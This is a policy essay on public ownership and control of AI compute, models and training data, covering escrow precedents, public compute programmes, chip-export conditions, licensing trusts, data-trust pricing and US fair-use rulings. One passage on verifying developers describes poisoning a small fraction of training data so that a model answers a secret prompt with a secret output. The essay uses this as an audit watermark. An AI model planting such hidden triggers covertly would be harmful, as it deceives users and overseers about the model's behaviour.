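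Locks on AI chips might do better commercially than escrowed encryption did in the 1990s, because alternatives are scarcer. A programmer can write and distribute encryption software from home, while only a few companies can make advanced AI chips. If all of them built in the same lock, buyers could not get equivalent hardware without it. But a large producer that left the lock out could advertise the difference, as suppliers of encryption without escrow could.

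### Which features went with success

| Case | Did the deposit stay useful in storage? | Who decided on release | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Algiers security account | Yes | A tribunal with members from both sides | Paid awards for decades, but Iran stopped topping it up |
| Qatar accounts | Mostly | The United States and Qatar | Iran denied access in 2023 and still in dispute in late 2026 |
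| Uranium bank | Yes | The IAEA's Director General, under agreed criteria | Fully stocked, with no known withdrawal |
| Source-code escrow | Only if the supplier kept it current | The escrow company, or an arbitrator or court in a dispute | In regular commercial use, with little independent evidence on quality |
| Clipper chip | Keys did not wear out | US agencies, on legal request | Circumvented in 1994 and soon abandoned |

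Most of the arrangements that lasted gave the decision to someone neither side controlled and tied it to an event an outsider could check. A bank can more easily tell whether a tribunal has made an award than whether a government has behaved well enough. A compute escrow could likewise have a panel decide whether a breach occurred and leave the host or key holders to carry out its ruling.

None of the five arrangements involved an asset that was both in continuous use and subject to forfeiture. Iran didn't need the $1 billion in the security account to run its hospitals from day to day, and a reactor operator can wait for a shipment if it has some fuel left. But a custodian that wrongly cuts off chips in daily use does harm within minutes. The panel would therefore need to rule quickly, which would leave less time for careful investigation. One compromise is to let the panel restrict large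 training runs immediately but require a longer process before it restricts essential services.

The Algiers and Qatar cases are the most useful pair to compare because they share so much. In both, banks in third countries held Iranian money under an arrangement between the same two hostile governments. The Algiers security account paid billions to Americans, while the Qatar account, which was supposed to benefit Iran, stayed shut. The tribunal may not explain the different outcomes, since the direction of payment differed too. Perhaps money moved in the Algiers case because the stronger government wanted it to. The uncertainty over whether the United States has paid the 2020 award also fits that explanation.

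Five cases that differ so much can't establish which feature caused success. They were also chosen because they are well known, which probably leaves out many arrangements that failed quietly or never got started. The depositor in Patell and Guest's proposal would be the United States, so the most worrying gap is that none of these cases involved a custodian taking something valuable from a great power against its will.

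## Compute and models held for public use

The uranium bank in Kazakhstan exists to supply countries that run short of fuel, not to punish broken promises. A public body could similarly hold compute and give time on it to people who couldn't otherwise afford it. The custodian would constantly have to decide who gets time next, and would rarely have to judge whether someone had cheated.

Governments already run schemes of this kind, which researchers call public compute. Davies and Vipra (2025), in *Computing Commons*, a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, sort them into four families:

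| Family | How it works | Example | A main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General-purpose public machines | The state pays for large supercomputers that serve many sciences | EuroHPC in Europe | It may spread its money too thinly across types of machine |
| Public machines for AI | The state pays for machines built around AI chips | The US and British research resources described below | Purchases can entrench the dominant suppliers |
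| Decentralised provision | Public money supports a network of smaller sites | City-owned data centres in China | Nobody has tried it with very large national investments |
| Market-based provision | The state subsidises time on commercial machines | Vouchers in India | It may simply subsidise incumbents |

### Where the capacity comes from

The simplest way for a government to provide compute for public use is to buy the machines, but it then has to guess what users will need. Britain built its ARCHER2 supercomputer entirely from general-purpose processors, which are poorly suited to AI research, and some people now think that was the wrong choice.

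Governments can also pool their contributions. The EU pays half the cost of EuroHPC, and its member states together pay the other half. Half of the machine time is reserved for researchers based in the EU, and the member states control the rest. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) is starting a $100 million programme for up to ten regional hubs. States, universities, philanthropists and companies are meant to help provide the machines, while NSF invests in coordination and training.

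In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) suggests that the United States and its allies could pool money for the largest training runs too. One precedent he uses is the F-35 fighter development programme, which groups partner countries into tiers by how much they paid and how early they get access. Under such a rule, the countries with the least compute of their own would probably get access last.

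A levy in kind would require the owners of large data centres to give up a share of their chips' time instead of paying a tax in money. If the owners of a million AI chips gave up 1% of that time, the public body would have the equivalent of 10,000 chips running all year, or about 88 million chip-hours. It would need an accurate count of each owner's chips, because an owner that hid some would owe less. It would also need rules to stop owners from offering time only on their oldest chips. Belfield mentions a related French proposal for a "1% AI" mechanism to fund computing infrastructure in developing countries.

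### Three programmes and their rules

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in the United States began as a pilot in January 2024, with $30 million from the federal government and $80 million from private partners. It connects researchers with computers and services that other institutions run. Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft are among the partners, according to Government Executive (2026), and the National Science Foundation counts more than 800 research projects so far.

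*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists federally supported systems that together have 1,360 chips of the H100 generation, as well as many older ones. The 1,360 newer chips are about a fifteenth of the number in the 20,000-chip Amazon cluster described in the opening section, and NAIRR shares some of these systems with other programmes.

Applicants for time on the machines submit a proposal of under three pages. At least two reviewers assess each proposal in a roughly monthly cycle, and a committee then matches successful projects with machines. Users must work through an eligible organisation based in the United States, finish within twelve months and make their results openly available.

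NSF is turning the National AI Research Resource pilot into a lasting programme. *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that NSF has awarded $35 million over five years for an operations centre, which will run a portal and provide training and support. A law would make the programme harder to reverse, and in 2026 senators reintroduced a bill to codify it, according to FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*. In September, MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource* said the pilot still lacked permanent status.

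Britain's AI Research Resource has two main machines. Isambard-AI in Bristol has 5,448 Nvidia chips and Dawn in Cambridge 1,024 Intel ones, according to the government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. The government expects to have invested about £350 million in the two by 2030, and has committed another £1 billion to expand the country's public capacity twentyfold.

Under the government's *AI open access call*, which closed in July 2026, researchers and companies could request between 50,000 and 1.4 million chip-hours on Isambard-AI, from a total of about 8 million. Each applicant scores up to five other applicants' proposals from a pool separate from their own, so they can't improve their own ranking by marking a rival down. Officials then sort the proposals into three tiers and, where there isn't enough computing time for everyone in a tier, choose partly at random.

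The largest of these awards is big enough to matter for the restrictions discussed earlier. If each chip does as much useful work as the H100 in the section on detection, 1.4 million chip-hours amounts to

$$1.4 \times 10^6 \times 3{,}600 \times 4 \times 10^{14} \approx 2 \times 10^{24} \text{ operations}$$

This is twice the limit on new models in the draft treaty of November 2025, so a country that signed the treaty would have to enforce that limit on its own public machines. But it is only 2% of a run of $10^{26}$ operations. Even all 8 million chip-hours would supply only a little over half of the compute that Belfield gives for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

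India mainly subsidises commercial compute. Davies and Vipra (2024), in *Mapping global approaches to public compute*, put the subsidies at $600 million. Their later report describes a version in which approved users, mostly researchers, non-profits or government organisations, choose the chips or cloud service they need and apply for a subsidy. The rules are meant to prevent resale, since users could otherwise sell subsidised chip-hours at the market price and keep the difference.

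Private spending is far larger. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. At that rate, they would spend as much as the NAIRR pilot's original $110 million in about 80 minutes and India's $600 million in just over seven hours. The comparison is rough because capital spending covers more than AI chips.

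Ellen Zegura, a senior NSF official, said the agency would be "priced out of" the very highest end of computing, FedScoop's *NSF’s AI agenda* reported. She wants researchers to have the next level down, close enough to the frontier that an idea tested on public machines could later move to larger ones. That may be enough for many users, since Davies and Vipra's interviewees said that most researchers and start-ups need a small group of chips and some technical help rather than a giant cluster.

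### What a fiduciary duty would add

These are public programmes, not trusts. Governments set their priorities and can change them, and no applicant has a beneficiary's right to have the machines managed in their interest.

The British rules let officials pause a project's access to make room for "high priority projects and urgent national requirements". Ministers could use this power to give Isambard-AI to a defence project for a month. If trustees held the machine instead, for scientific research, they would first have to ask whether the interruption served that purpose. If they gave in to ministers without good reason, someone entitled to enforce the trust could take them to court.

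A duty of undivided loyalty would also affect who makes the decisions. Every organisation that supplies resources to NAIRR has a representative on the committee that matches projects with machines. Suppliers know what their machines can do, but they may favour projects that promote their products. NAIRR lets applicants who want only government-funded machines ask to be hidden from its non-government partners. Trustees would probably have to go further and limit suppliers to giving advice.

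Public compute is vulnerable to changes of policy. Britain, for example, paused a planned supercomputer that would have cost about £900 million. Once trustees owned the machines, a new government could not easily take them back. But a trust can protect only what someone has already given it, and it would need income to replace its AI chips, which go out of date within a few years.

Trustees could be loyal to the public and still not know whether cancer researchers should come before start-ups or schools. The trust's founding document would have to set some of these priorities, and the trustees would have to use their judgement for the rest.

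### Chips as a reward for accepting safety rules

Belfield proposes making states' access to compute depend on whether they follow international safety rules. An International AI Agency would develop the rules and check compliance. Members of a separate Secure Chips Agreement would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to states the agency had found compliant. A state found non-compliant could regain access by correcting the problem. The precedent is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to countries that don't meet the IAEA's safeguards.

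A state that breaks the rules loses its next shipment of chips, but nobody has to hand over chips they already own, as they would in an escrow. Belfield argues that losing a shipment would hurt because chips soon go out of date, which makes stockpiling difficult. At the growth rate cited earlier for Nvidia's chips, a country's share of the world's computing power would halve every ten months if it were cut off from new ones.

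The penalty therefore takes effect slowly. It could influence a government that hopes to stay competitive for years, but it would barely affect one that expected a decisive advantage within six months. It also does little to reassure anyone about the United States, which would be among the countries doing the withholding, so Patell and Guest's problem of how to bind the leading power would remain.

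Belfield raises several objections himself. Restricting chips encourages smuggling, domestic chip production and algorithms that need less compute. States that import many chips but lack effective AI rules, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, might resent a divide between those allowed to have the technology and those who are not. China might see the agreement as another hostile act.

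Belfield replies mainly by pointing to the export controls in force when he wrote, in September 2024. He argues that they already created the same incentives to smuggle, and that most assessments found little smuggling. Scher and colleagues' later estimate that 100,000 to a million H100s were smuggled into China makes this hard to accept. Belfield's answer on China is stronger. The controls cut China off from advanced chips without offering a way to regain access, whereas the agreement would let it earn access by accepting rules that others could verify. Even so, he thought an agency without China was more likely.

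The reward for compliance is permission to buy chips, which may be worth little to poorer countries. Belfield also proposes that the agency promote access and the sharing of benefits, but a country that can't pay for chips would need something like the "1% AI" fund as well.

### A trust that owns the model

A public body could also own models. RadicalxChange's *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026), an essay from an organisation that designs alternatives to conventional ownership, adapts a system called partial common ownership to AI models above a certain level of capability:

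1. A public trust owns the model and never sells it.
2. A company that has passed a safety review holds a licence to develop and run the model, and names the price of that licence itself.
3. The company pays a recurring fee to a public fund, calculated from the price it has named.
4. If another approved company offers that price, the first company must give up the licence.

A more capable operator can always buy the licence at the price its holder names, whereas an ordinary owner can leave an asset idle or refuse to sell it to someone who would use it better. The fee rises with the named price, which discourages the holder from setting it absurdly high to prevent a sale. If the holder names a low price to save on fees, it risks losing the licence.

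Suppose that a licence is worth $10 billion to its holder and that the fee is 5% a year. By declaring a value of only $8 billion, the holder saves 5% of the missing $2 billion, or $100 million a year. If a rival then takes the licence, the holder receives $8 billion for something worth $10 billion to it and loses $2 billion. With a yearly chance $p$ of losing the licence, the expected gain from understating the price (in billions of dollars) is

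$$0.05 \times 2 - p \times 2 = (0.05 - p) \times 2$$

Understating therefore pays only if the yearly chance of losing the licence is below 5%. The holder gains $80 million a year by understating if that chance is 1%, but loses $100 million a year if it is 10%. The threshold is the same however large the understatement, although a lower price will attract more buyers and so raise $p$.

When the chance is above 5%, the holder is instead tempted to name a price above the true value, pay a little more in fees and hope that someone buys. The holder will declare the true value only if the chance of a sale at that price is about equal to the fee, so whoever sets the fee needs a good estimate of how often licences will be sold.

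The most advanced models may rarely have a credible buyer. Few companies could run such a model and raise billions of dollars to license it, and the safety review would exclude some of them. RadicalxChange replies that one credible buyer is enough. Taiwan used a similar system for land from 1954 to 1977, and only the state could force a sale. But a government taking this role for AI would need several billion dollars available and an operator ready to take over.

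Land is also easier to hold in trust than a model, because a farmer who sells a field can't keep a copy of it. A company that gave up its licence could secretly keep the model's weights and continue to use them. To prevent this, the trust would have to either keep the weights on machines it controlled and let operators use them remotely, or inspect former operators much as states would be inspected under a treaty. Either way, a trust that owned models would probably need some control over compute too.

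The essay presents what it calls one of the best arguments against its own scheme. The company that can pay the most for a field will usually make the most productive use of it. But the highest bidder for an AI model is the company that expects to extract the most revenue from it, and the public may want to restrain that extraction. A hospital network that would use the model for diagnosis could lose to a company that would use it for addictive advertising.

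Under the scheme, democratic institutions would decide which uses are permissible, and operators would compete only within those limits. Protecting the public interest would therefore depend mostly on how well the limits were set. The annual fee may even add to the pressure for revenue, since the holder of a $10 billion licence would have to earn $500 million a year to pay it. A trust could instead choose operators by how well they served the public, but it would then lose the price signal, which is the scheme's main attraction.

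### Funds that own shares in AI companies

Two other proposals would give the public shares in AI companies and leave the models with their developers. RadicalxChange describes one of them, Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. Under the bill, large AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, would transfer half of their equity to a national fund through a one-time tax paid in stock. The fund would pay every American a dividend. The other proposal, in a paper OpenAI published in spring 2026, is a public wealth fund for which AI companies would provide the initial money or assets. The bill would take effect only if it became law, and the paper doesn't oblige OpenAI to contribute anything.

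RadicalxChange prefers a collective fund to giving each person shares. When Russia gave citizens shares in state enterprises in the 1990s, well-placed people quickly bought them at low prices, creating an oligarchy. Trustees or fund managers who can't sell the public's stake would prevent a repeat.

A share fund is simpler than a trust that owns models because markets and investors already value companies, and nobody has to transfer weights or approve new operators. The public would also profit from a company's other sales. But the fund would have influence only if its shares carried votes and it used them. Without votes, it could not stop a use that a trust could forbid in a model's licence, and it would receive dividends from that use.

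The dividend might be small, at least at first. If the fund held shares worth $1 trillion and paid out 4% a year (both figures are invented), each of about 340 million Americans would receive roughly $118 a year. That would help a poor household a little, but it wouldn't replace a lost wage.

### Whether the benefits would reach the public

Public compute programmes still buy from the companies whose dominance they are meant to offset. Isambard-AI runs on Nvidia chips. In July 2026 the British programme also began a pilot, the *Cloud access call*, that gives researchers credits to spend with approved cloud providers. Davies and Vipra warn that a government can weaken its bargaining position by asking specifically for AI hardware, because so few companies sell it. They recommend testing equipment from smaller firms and regulating the dominant ones, but see little chance that most countries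 could soon make their own advanced chips.

Donated compute creates another kind of dependence, since the donor can withdraw it. January 2026 slides by Dahan and colleagues appear to list Nvidia's, Amazon's and Google's cloud services as paused within NAIRR. Researchers who had built their work around one of those services would have had to move it.

Public compute may go to the people who need it least. Davies and Vipra found that programmes risk serving a small group already familiar with public compute. The British call for proposals took applicants' previous use of AI chips into account, which is a sensible guard against waste but favours people who already had access. A separate route for beginners offers up to 10,000 chip-hours, and NAIRR has a similar short award for new projects. A company could also use public machines to develop a product and keep all the profit, since Davies and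 Vipra found that few programmes ask for a share of profits or equity. Programmes usually require open publication instead, which helps everyone, including the largest AI companies.

A trust or wealth fund would attract people who want to control it. Before writing its essay, RadicalxChange held a discussion where participants worried that collective funds become less trustworthy as they grow. Any government would have reason to want control of a fund that owned half of several leading AI companies, as would any company that wanted favourable treatment. Independent trustees would help only if the people who appointed them were also independent.

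Another concern from the same discussion is that public ownership might weaken public oversight. Suppose a regulator is considering a six-month halt in training a dangerous model. If every voter receives a dividend from the developer, the halt will cost each of them money, and the developer can tell them how much. RadicalxChange argues that owners also have a reason to shape what they own. That seems more likely if ownership includes a say over how companies use the technology, as it could in the licensing scheme, than if it brings only a payment.

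An American fund would also pay no dividend to people outside the United States, who produced much of the writing and art used to train these models.

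## How a data trust would bargain with AI developers

A national dividend pays everyone in a country alike, whether or not their work helped to train a model. A data trust would start with the people who supplied the data. In outline, it would work like this:

1. People or institutions assign rights over their data to the trust, or authorise it to exercise those rights for them.
2. The trustees set terms, such as a price, the permitted uses and a ban on passing the data to anyone else.
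3. An AI developer applies for a licence and describes what it wants to train.
4. The trustees refuse, accept or negotiate, and a successful applicant signs a contract.
5. The trust monitors the developer's use of the data and can sue if the developer breaks the contract.
6. The trust pays the proceeds to contributors or spends them on a purpose named in its founding document.

Contributors pool their data because each has almost nothing to bargain with alone. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) calls it well established that one work in a massive training set is often worth close to nothing at the margin. A developer therefore loses very little when one photographer turns down its offer. It might lose a lot when fifty thousand photographers refuse together, but only if it has no other lawful way to get their pictures.

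### Rights that trustees can hold

Nobody ordinarily owns a fact. If a nurse measures a patient's blood pressure, neither of them acquires property in the number, and anyone who learns it can repeat it. A trust would therefore hold rights over data, as McFarlane proposed, and these differ a good deal in what they let trustees do:

| Right | What trustees could do with it | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
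| Copyright | License copies of texts, pictures and code, and sue over unauthorised ones | Doesn't cover bare facts, and has exceptions |
| Contract | Set terms in return for access to data that isn't public | Binds only those who agreed to it |
| Data protection | Request a copy of someone's personal data, demand its deletion or object to its use | Covers only personal data, and the person may withdraw the trust's authority |

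Copyright is the easiest right to put into a data trust, because it is already property that an owner can transfer to trustees. But many contributors have given away some of their rights. The terms of a typical discussion site let the site license its users' posts to others, so the site gets the money. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (2026) examined 73 public data deals and found that most of the value went to companies that aggregate data. Reddit had licences worth $203 million, and none of that money went to its volunteers.

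A contract is most useful for material that the public hasn't seen, such as a newspaper's unpublished archive. The trust can demand almost any lawful condition before it opens the archive. But if a licensee leaks the files, the contract doesn't bind another company that finds them online.

Data protection rights are harder to pool. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a person can ask a company to erase their personal data, and a trust could make such requests for thousands of people at once. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) adds that a trust would know which developers had received the data, whereas an individual often doesn't. Removing the data's influence from a model already trained on it is much harder than deleting a file, and researchers are still working on methods.

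Personal data also often concerns more than one person. Henderson and Prewitt (2023), in *Data Coalitions & Escrow Agents*, give the example of someone who sends a DNA sample to a testing company and reveals information about relatives who might have wanted to keep it private. They argue that groups rather than individuals should therefore decide on such disclosures. This is a reason to have trusts, but a trustee who owes loyalty to a member may have no duty to that member's relatives.

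### Many trusts or one

In their 2019 proposal, Delacroix and Lawrence imagined many trusts with different aims. One might share health data freely with researchers, while another might license its members' data only at a high price. People would choose the trust that suited them and could switch if it served them badly. This would give trustees a reason to do their job well even if nobody sued.

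The same competition would weaken the trusts against a large buyer. If five trusts hold similar photographs, a developer can use each trust's offer to push down the others' prices. Henderson and Prewitt describe this race to the bottom among individual sellers, each of whom may as well sell first, and for less, if someone else will sell similar data anyway.

Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar prefer one public trust for each country with a large AI industry. The trust would itself collect a huge dataset from the internet, within copyright and privacy law, rather than wait for people to sign up, and would license the data to commercial developers. It would also seek data that outsiders can't scrape, including users' data held by companies such as Google and Meta and the ratings that paid workers give to AI outputs. Users could choose to transfer their data, or the government could require companies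 to hand it over. In *Reclaiming the digital commons*, a summary of the proposal, Chan and Bradley (2023) write that a British version would also hold material from the BBC and the British Library.

Developers would pay the trust a share of their revenue. Part of it would go to the public as a "Digital Commons Dividend", and part to the occupations that AI disrupts most, for example through grants to artists. Each person's dividend might be small. A 5% royalty on $100 billion of annual revenue (both figures are invented) would raise $5 billion, or about $15 a year for each of 340 million Americans. The same amount could instead fund 100,000 grants of $50,000.

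The public trust gains bargaining power but reduces personal choice. It serves the public as a whole, so its trustees might reasonably accept a low royalty to keep AI cheap for everyone, even if most illustrators wanted them to refuse. If the law gave this trust control of all commercial training, an illustrator who disagreed couldn't take her work to a rival trust.

Cooperatives and unions divide up authority differently:

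| | Who sets the terms | What members can do about bad decisions | Where its power comes from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data trust | Independent trustees | Sue for breach of duty | Rights that the trustees hold |
| Data cooperative | Members, or managers they elect | Vote the managers out | Data that members pool and control together |
| Data union | Negotiators acting for members | Replace them or leave | A threat to withhold data together |

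Garrido-Merchán compares the data cooperative to a credit union, a bank owned by its customers. In practice the forms overlap. A cooperative could appoint trustees to hold its members' copyrights, and Henderson and Prewitt treat cooperatives, unions and trusts as kinds of "data coalition".

### How a public trust would check on developers

A developer that joined Chan and colleagues' scheme would promise to train only on data from the trust. To check that the developer had used its dataset at all, the trust could alter a tiny part of the data so that a model trained on it gave a secret answer to a secret prompt, then try the prompt on the finished model. Chan and colleagues cite research in which altering 0.01% of a set of captioned images was enough to make a model give a chosen caption to a chosen picture. They don't know whether any method can make such changes hard to find, reliable and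 harmless to the model all at once.

Hidden marks also can't show whether the developer added other data. To check this, the trust would re-run parts of the training from saved snapshots, as treaty inspectors might. It would also test whether the starting weights were random, because a developer could otherwise secretly train a model on its own data and then begin the official run from those weights.

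Finally, the developer might offer customers a different model from the one it had shown the trust. A cloud provider could compare fingerprints of the two models before agreeing to run the customer version. If the developer used its own machines, the trust could send both models unusual prompts and compare the probabilities they assigned to possible answers. Chan and colleagues concede that the trust could do little if only the developer had the final weights.

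Enforcing its terms would be expensive for a data trust. It would need its own compute, or a partner with compute, to repeat parts of a training run.

Developers would need a reason to accept such scrutiny, and Chan and colleagues suggest several. The trust could offer a cleaner and better documented dataset than most companies could assemble, and developers might face less liability for harms traced to the data. The trust could also award a label, like the Fair Trade mark, for customers who care how companies treat contributors. Finally, the government could require the trust's permission for commercial training on scraped data.

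The trust would probably have to rely mainly on the compulsory version. A label helps only if enough customers will pay extra for it, and the largest developers already know how to collect and clean data. Chan and colleagues also expected the trust to attract developers by licensing the many web pages whose owners reserve all rights, but such a licence is worth little to a developer that believes it can train on those pages without one.

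### Setting a price

A data trust must decide how much to charge and how to divide the money among its sources. Economists' standard method for dividing it is the Shapley value, which pays each source the average value it adds across every order in which the sources could have joined.

Suppose a model trained only on news would earn $6 million, one trained only on code would earn $2 million, and one trained on both would earn $12 million. If news joins first, it adds $6 million and code then adds another $6 million. If code joins first, it adds $2 million and news adds $10 million. Averaging the two orders gives

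$$\text{news} = \frac{6 + 10}{2} = 8 \qquad \text{code} = \frac{6 + 2}{2} = 4$$

Calculating Shapley values exactly for $n$ sources requires the value of $2^n$ combinations, or more than a billion for 30 sources. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) reduces the work by sampling 64 random orders and retraining small stand-in models, which would take fewer than 2,000 evaluations for 30 sources. According to *Compensation Design* (2026), a start-up called Parallel estimates Shapley values to pay publishers and creators when AI agents use their work.

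AI companies object that even estimating the value of data costs more than most data is worth. RadicalxChange reports a reply by the economist Glen Weyl and the computer scientist Raul Castro Fernandez, who argue that the money only needs to be divided fairly between kinds of contributor, without an exact price for each item. Developers already produce the information needed to do this. Scaling laws, the measured relationships between a model's inputs and its performance, indicate how large the total should be, and it can then be divided using the training mixture, the proportions in which the developer combines its sources.

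RadicalxChange describes the method in words, and the calculation below is just one simple way to put numbers on it. It uses a scaling law given in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026):

$$L = E + A\,C^{-\phi} + B\,D^{-\phi}$$

Here $L$ is the model's prediction error, $C$ is compute and $D$ is the amount of data. $E$ is the error that no amount of compute or data would remove, and researchers estimate $A$, $B$ and $\phi$ by experiment. More compute can partly make up for less data, so the cost of the extra compute limits what a developer would pay for the data.

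For illustration, let $\phi = 0.3$ and choose units so that $C$ and $D$ both start at 1 and $A$ and $B$ are both 0.1. Suppose that compute for the run costs $1 billion and that a trust withholds 20% of the data. The data term rises to $0.1 \times 0.8^{-0.3} \approx 0.107$. To keep the same error, the developer must cut the compute term to 0.093, which takes

$$C = \left(\frac{0.093}{0.1}\right)^{-1/0.3} \approx 1.27$$

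or 27% more compute. The developer would therefore pay at most about $270 million for the trust's data. Other shares give very different results:

| Data withheld | Extra compute needed | Most the developer would pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One book of 100,000 words out of 10 trillion | 0.000001% | $10 |
| 1% | 1% | $10 million |
| 20% | 27% | $270 million |
| 50% | 140% | $1.4 billion |
| 80% | 2,430% | $24 billion |

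Four separate trusts with 20% each could charge at most $270 million apiece, or about $1.1 billion in total, if the developer could always buy from the other three. One trust with all 80% could in theory demand over twenty times as much, although the developer would abandon the model rather than pay more than it was worth. This increase in pricing power is the reason to bargain collectively, and also the reason for the fear that a data trust could become an abusive monopoly.

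Suppose the trust with 20% settles for $100 million, and the material the developer drew from it in training was 50% news, 30% forum posts and 20% books. Dividing the payment in proportion to this mixture would give these groups $50 million, $30 million and $20 million.

Dividing the payment by each dataset's share of the training mixture is simple but imprecise, because it ignores how datasets interact. Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026) note in *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* that datasets from different domains often affect each other's usefulness when combined. In the Shapley example, dividing by an equal mixture would have given news and code $6 million each, instead of $8 million and $4 million. The developer also chooses the mixture and might be the only party that knows it, so the trust would need an audit.

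The total is also uncertain. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) lists measuring data's contribution to production as an open problem in the field. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* finds that developers can reuse a scarce collection 15 to 20 times if they mix it with general data. A developer that lost 20% of its data could therefore repeat some of the rest, and would pay less than the table suggests.

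How the trust divides money among individuals affects who joins. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) models two contributors, one of whom makes better work at a higher cost. An equal split gives her the weaker incentive to take part relative to the quality of her work. Paying by quality corrects this without changing the platform's profit or the creators' total income. According to the paper, payment can also increase displacement, presumably because it attracts data that makes the AI a better substitute for the people who contributed it.

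A trust must also choose between fixed fees and royalties. A start-up with no revenue could afford a 2% royalty but not a $100 million fee. Under a royalty, contributors would share the proceeds if the model succeeded but might get nothing if it failed. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025) favours exploring revenue sharing, on the grounds that probably only the richest companies could pay creators up front, even at modest rates. Charging every developer the same large fee could therefore protect the richest companies, which the trust was meant to restrain, from smaller competitors.

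### The Anthropic memo of 2021

In the summer of 2021, a few months after Anthropic's founding, its leaders circulated an early plan for sharing revenue in a memo called "An Economic Model for Compensating Data Producers". The memo became public as an exhibit in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit by authors over the company's use of their books.

According to RadicalxChange, the memo argues that large, centralised companies were training AI on many people's labour, keeping the profits and, in the long run, making that labour obsolete. It predicts that AI companies would become unpopular but keep taking data, that creators would try to restrict access to their work, and that governments would eventually crack down, probably on AI in general. It proposes giving data producers a share of the profits from a model they helped train, through equity in proportion to their contribution, as if the model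 were a company. Anthropic and others would grant these stakes voluntarily at first, and the practice might later become a legal right.

It isn't clear who wrote the memo. RadicalxChange's *Anthropic's Unsealed Memo Validates Data Dignity* (2026) attributes it to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In a later essay, the organisation says the author is unknown, and that margin notes show Amodei, co-founder Chris Olah and researcher Andy Jones taking the idea seriously. RadicalxChange campaigns for payments of this kind, so it has an interest in presenting the memo as support for them.

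In recorded comments, Amodei identified the main obstacle as "collective action problems". A company that shares its profits with contributors has less to spend on its next model than competitors that take the same data for free. RadicalxChange says that five years later no AI company had built or publicly proposed a profit-sharing scheme of this kind.

A data trust would partly solve this problem by asking every developer for payment. Its trustees could also refuse to license data for the next model, whereas under the memo's voluntary grant of equity, the company sets the formula and can change it for the next model.

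### What US courts allow developers to take

A threat to withhold data has little force if the developer can legally use the data anyway. American AI companies rely on fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without the owner's permission. Courts consider four factors, including the purpose of the use and its effect on the market for the original.

In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz* that training Anthropic's Claude models on legally acquired books was fair use. Ball's *Anthropic Code Crisis Creates Copyright Contradiction* (2026) quotes him as writing that authors "cannot rightly exclude anyone from using their works for training". But Anthropic had also downloaded millions of books from pirate sites and kept them in a permanent library. Sher Tremonte's *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026) explains that Alsup treated the library as a separate use that the fair use doctrine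 didn't protect.

Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, and the court gave final approval on 20 July 2026. According to Mediafax's *SUA. Acord de 1,5 miliarde de dolari aprobat*, lawyers for the authors said that rights holders had claimed payment for more than 92% of the roughly 480,000 works covered. Some authors and publishers thought the terms were inadequate, left the settlement and are suing separately.

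The settlement pays about $3,000 per work before costs, which is 300 times what a single book was worth in the pricing example. That figure reflects liability for piracy more than the value of training data. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 per wilfully infringed work, so Anthropic risked owing up to $72 billion. Mondaq's *What You Need To Know About The Anthropic AI Copyright Settlement* adds that the agreement covers only past conduct and sets up no system for future licensing.

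Under Alsup's reasoning, a trust couldn't charge much for published books. If a second-hand copy costs $15 and scanning it costs a few dollars more, a developer can get the text for under $20 and train on it without asking the author. The trust could charge more only for something scanning doesn't provide, such as a clean digital file or protection from lawsuits.

That protection has some value because the law remains uncertain. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer in *Kadrey v. Meta*, but largely because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to their market. He suggested that better-prepared plaintiffs would often win. Earlier in 2025, a court in Delaware had rejected a fair use defense in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, where a company had used a competitor's legal material to build its own search tool. These are trial court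 decisions, which other courts need not follow.

Anthropic lists copyright liability as a risk in its October 2026 share prospectus, while defending its practices as fair use, according to ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld's *Anthropic’s IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (2026). In September, its lawyers argued in a case brought by music publishers that a general-purpose model requires essentially all the text publicly available on the web, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic replies that it needed essentially all public web text* (2026). If a court rejected the fair-use defence, that claim would help the publishers in any negotiation, since a buyer that needs everything can't easily walk away. But the claim is also an argument for fair use, because no company could get permission from everyone who has ever posted online.

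The legal scholar Matthew Sag makes a related argument against collective licensing. ASCAP, an American society that collects royalties for songwriters, can count how often a radio station plays a song. Sag says that nobody can reliably trace which works influenced an AI model's answer, so an equivalent body for training data couldn't pay by use and would mostly reward large rights holders that already have deals. Weyl and Castro Fernandez's method avoids tracing individual answers by paying for broad categories of data. As Sag fears, the payment would work more like a tax shared among occupations than like a songwriter's royalty. That may not matter much for a public trust that spends its income on grants or a dividend.

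### Where a trust would still have something to sell

A data trust would have more bargaining power over new and unreleased material than over material developers have already scraped, because it could not get back the copies they keep. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2024 that developers would use up the stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032, which would make private archives more valuable.

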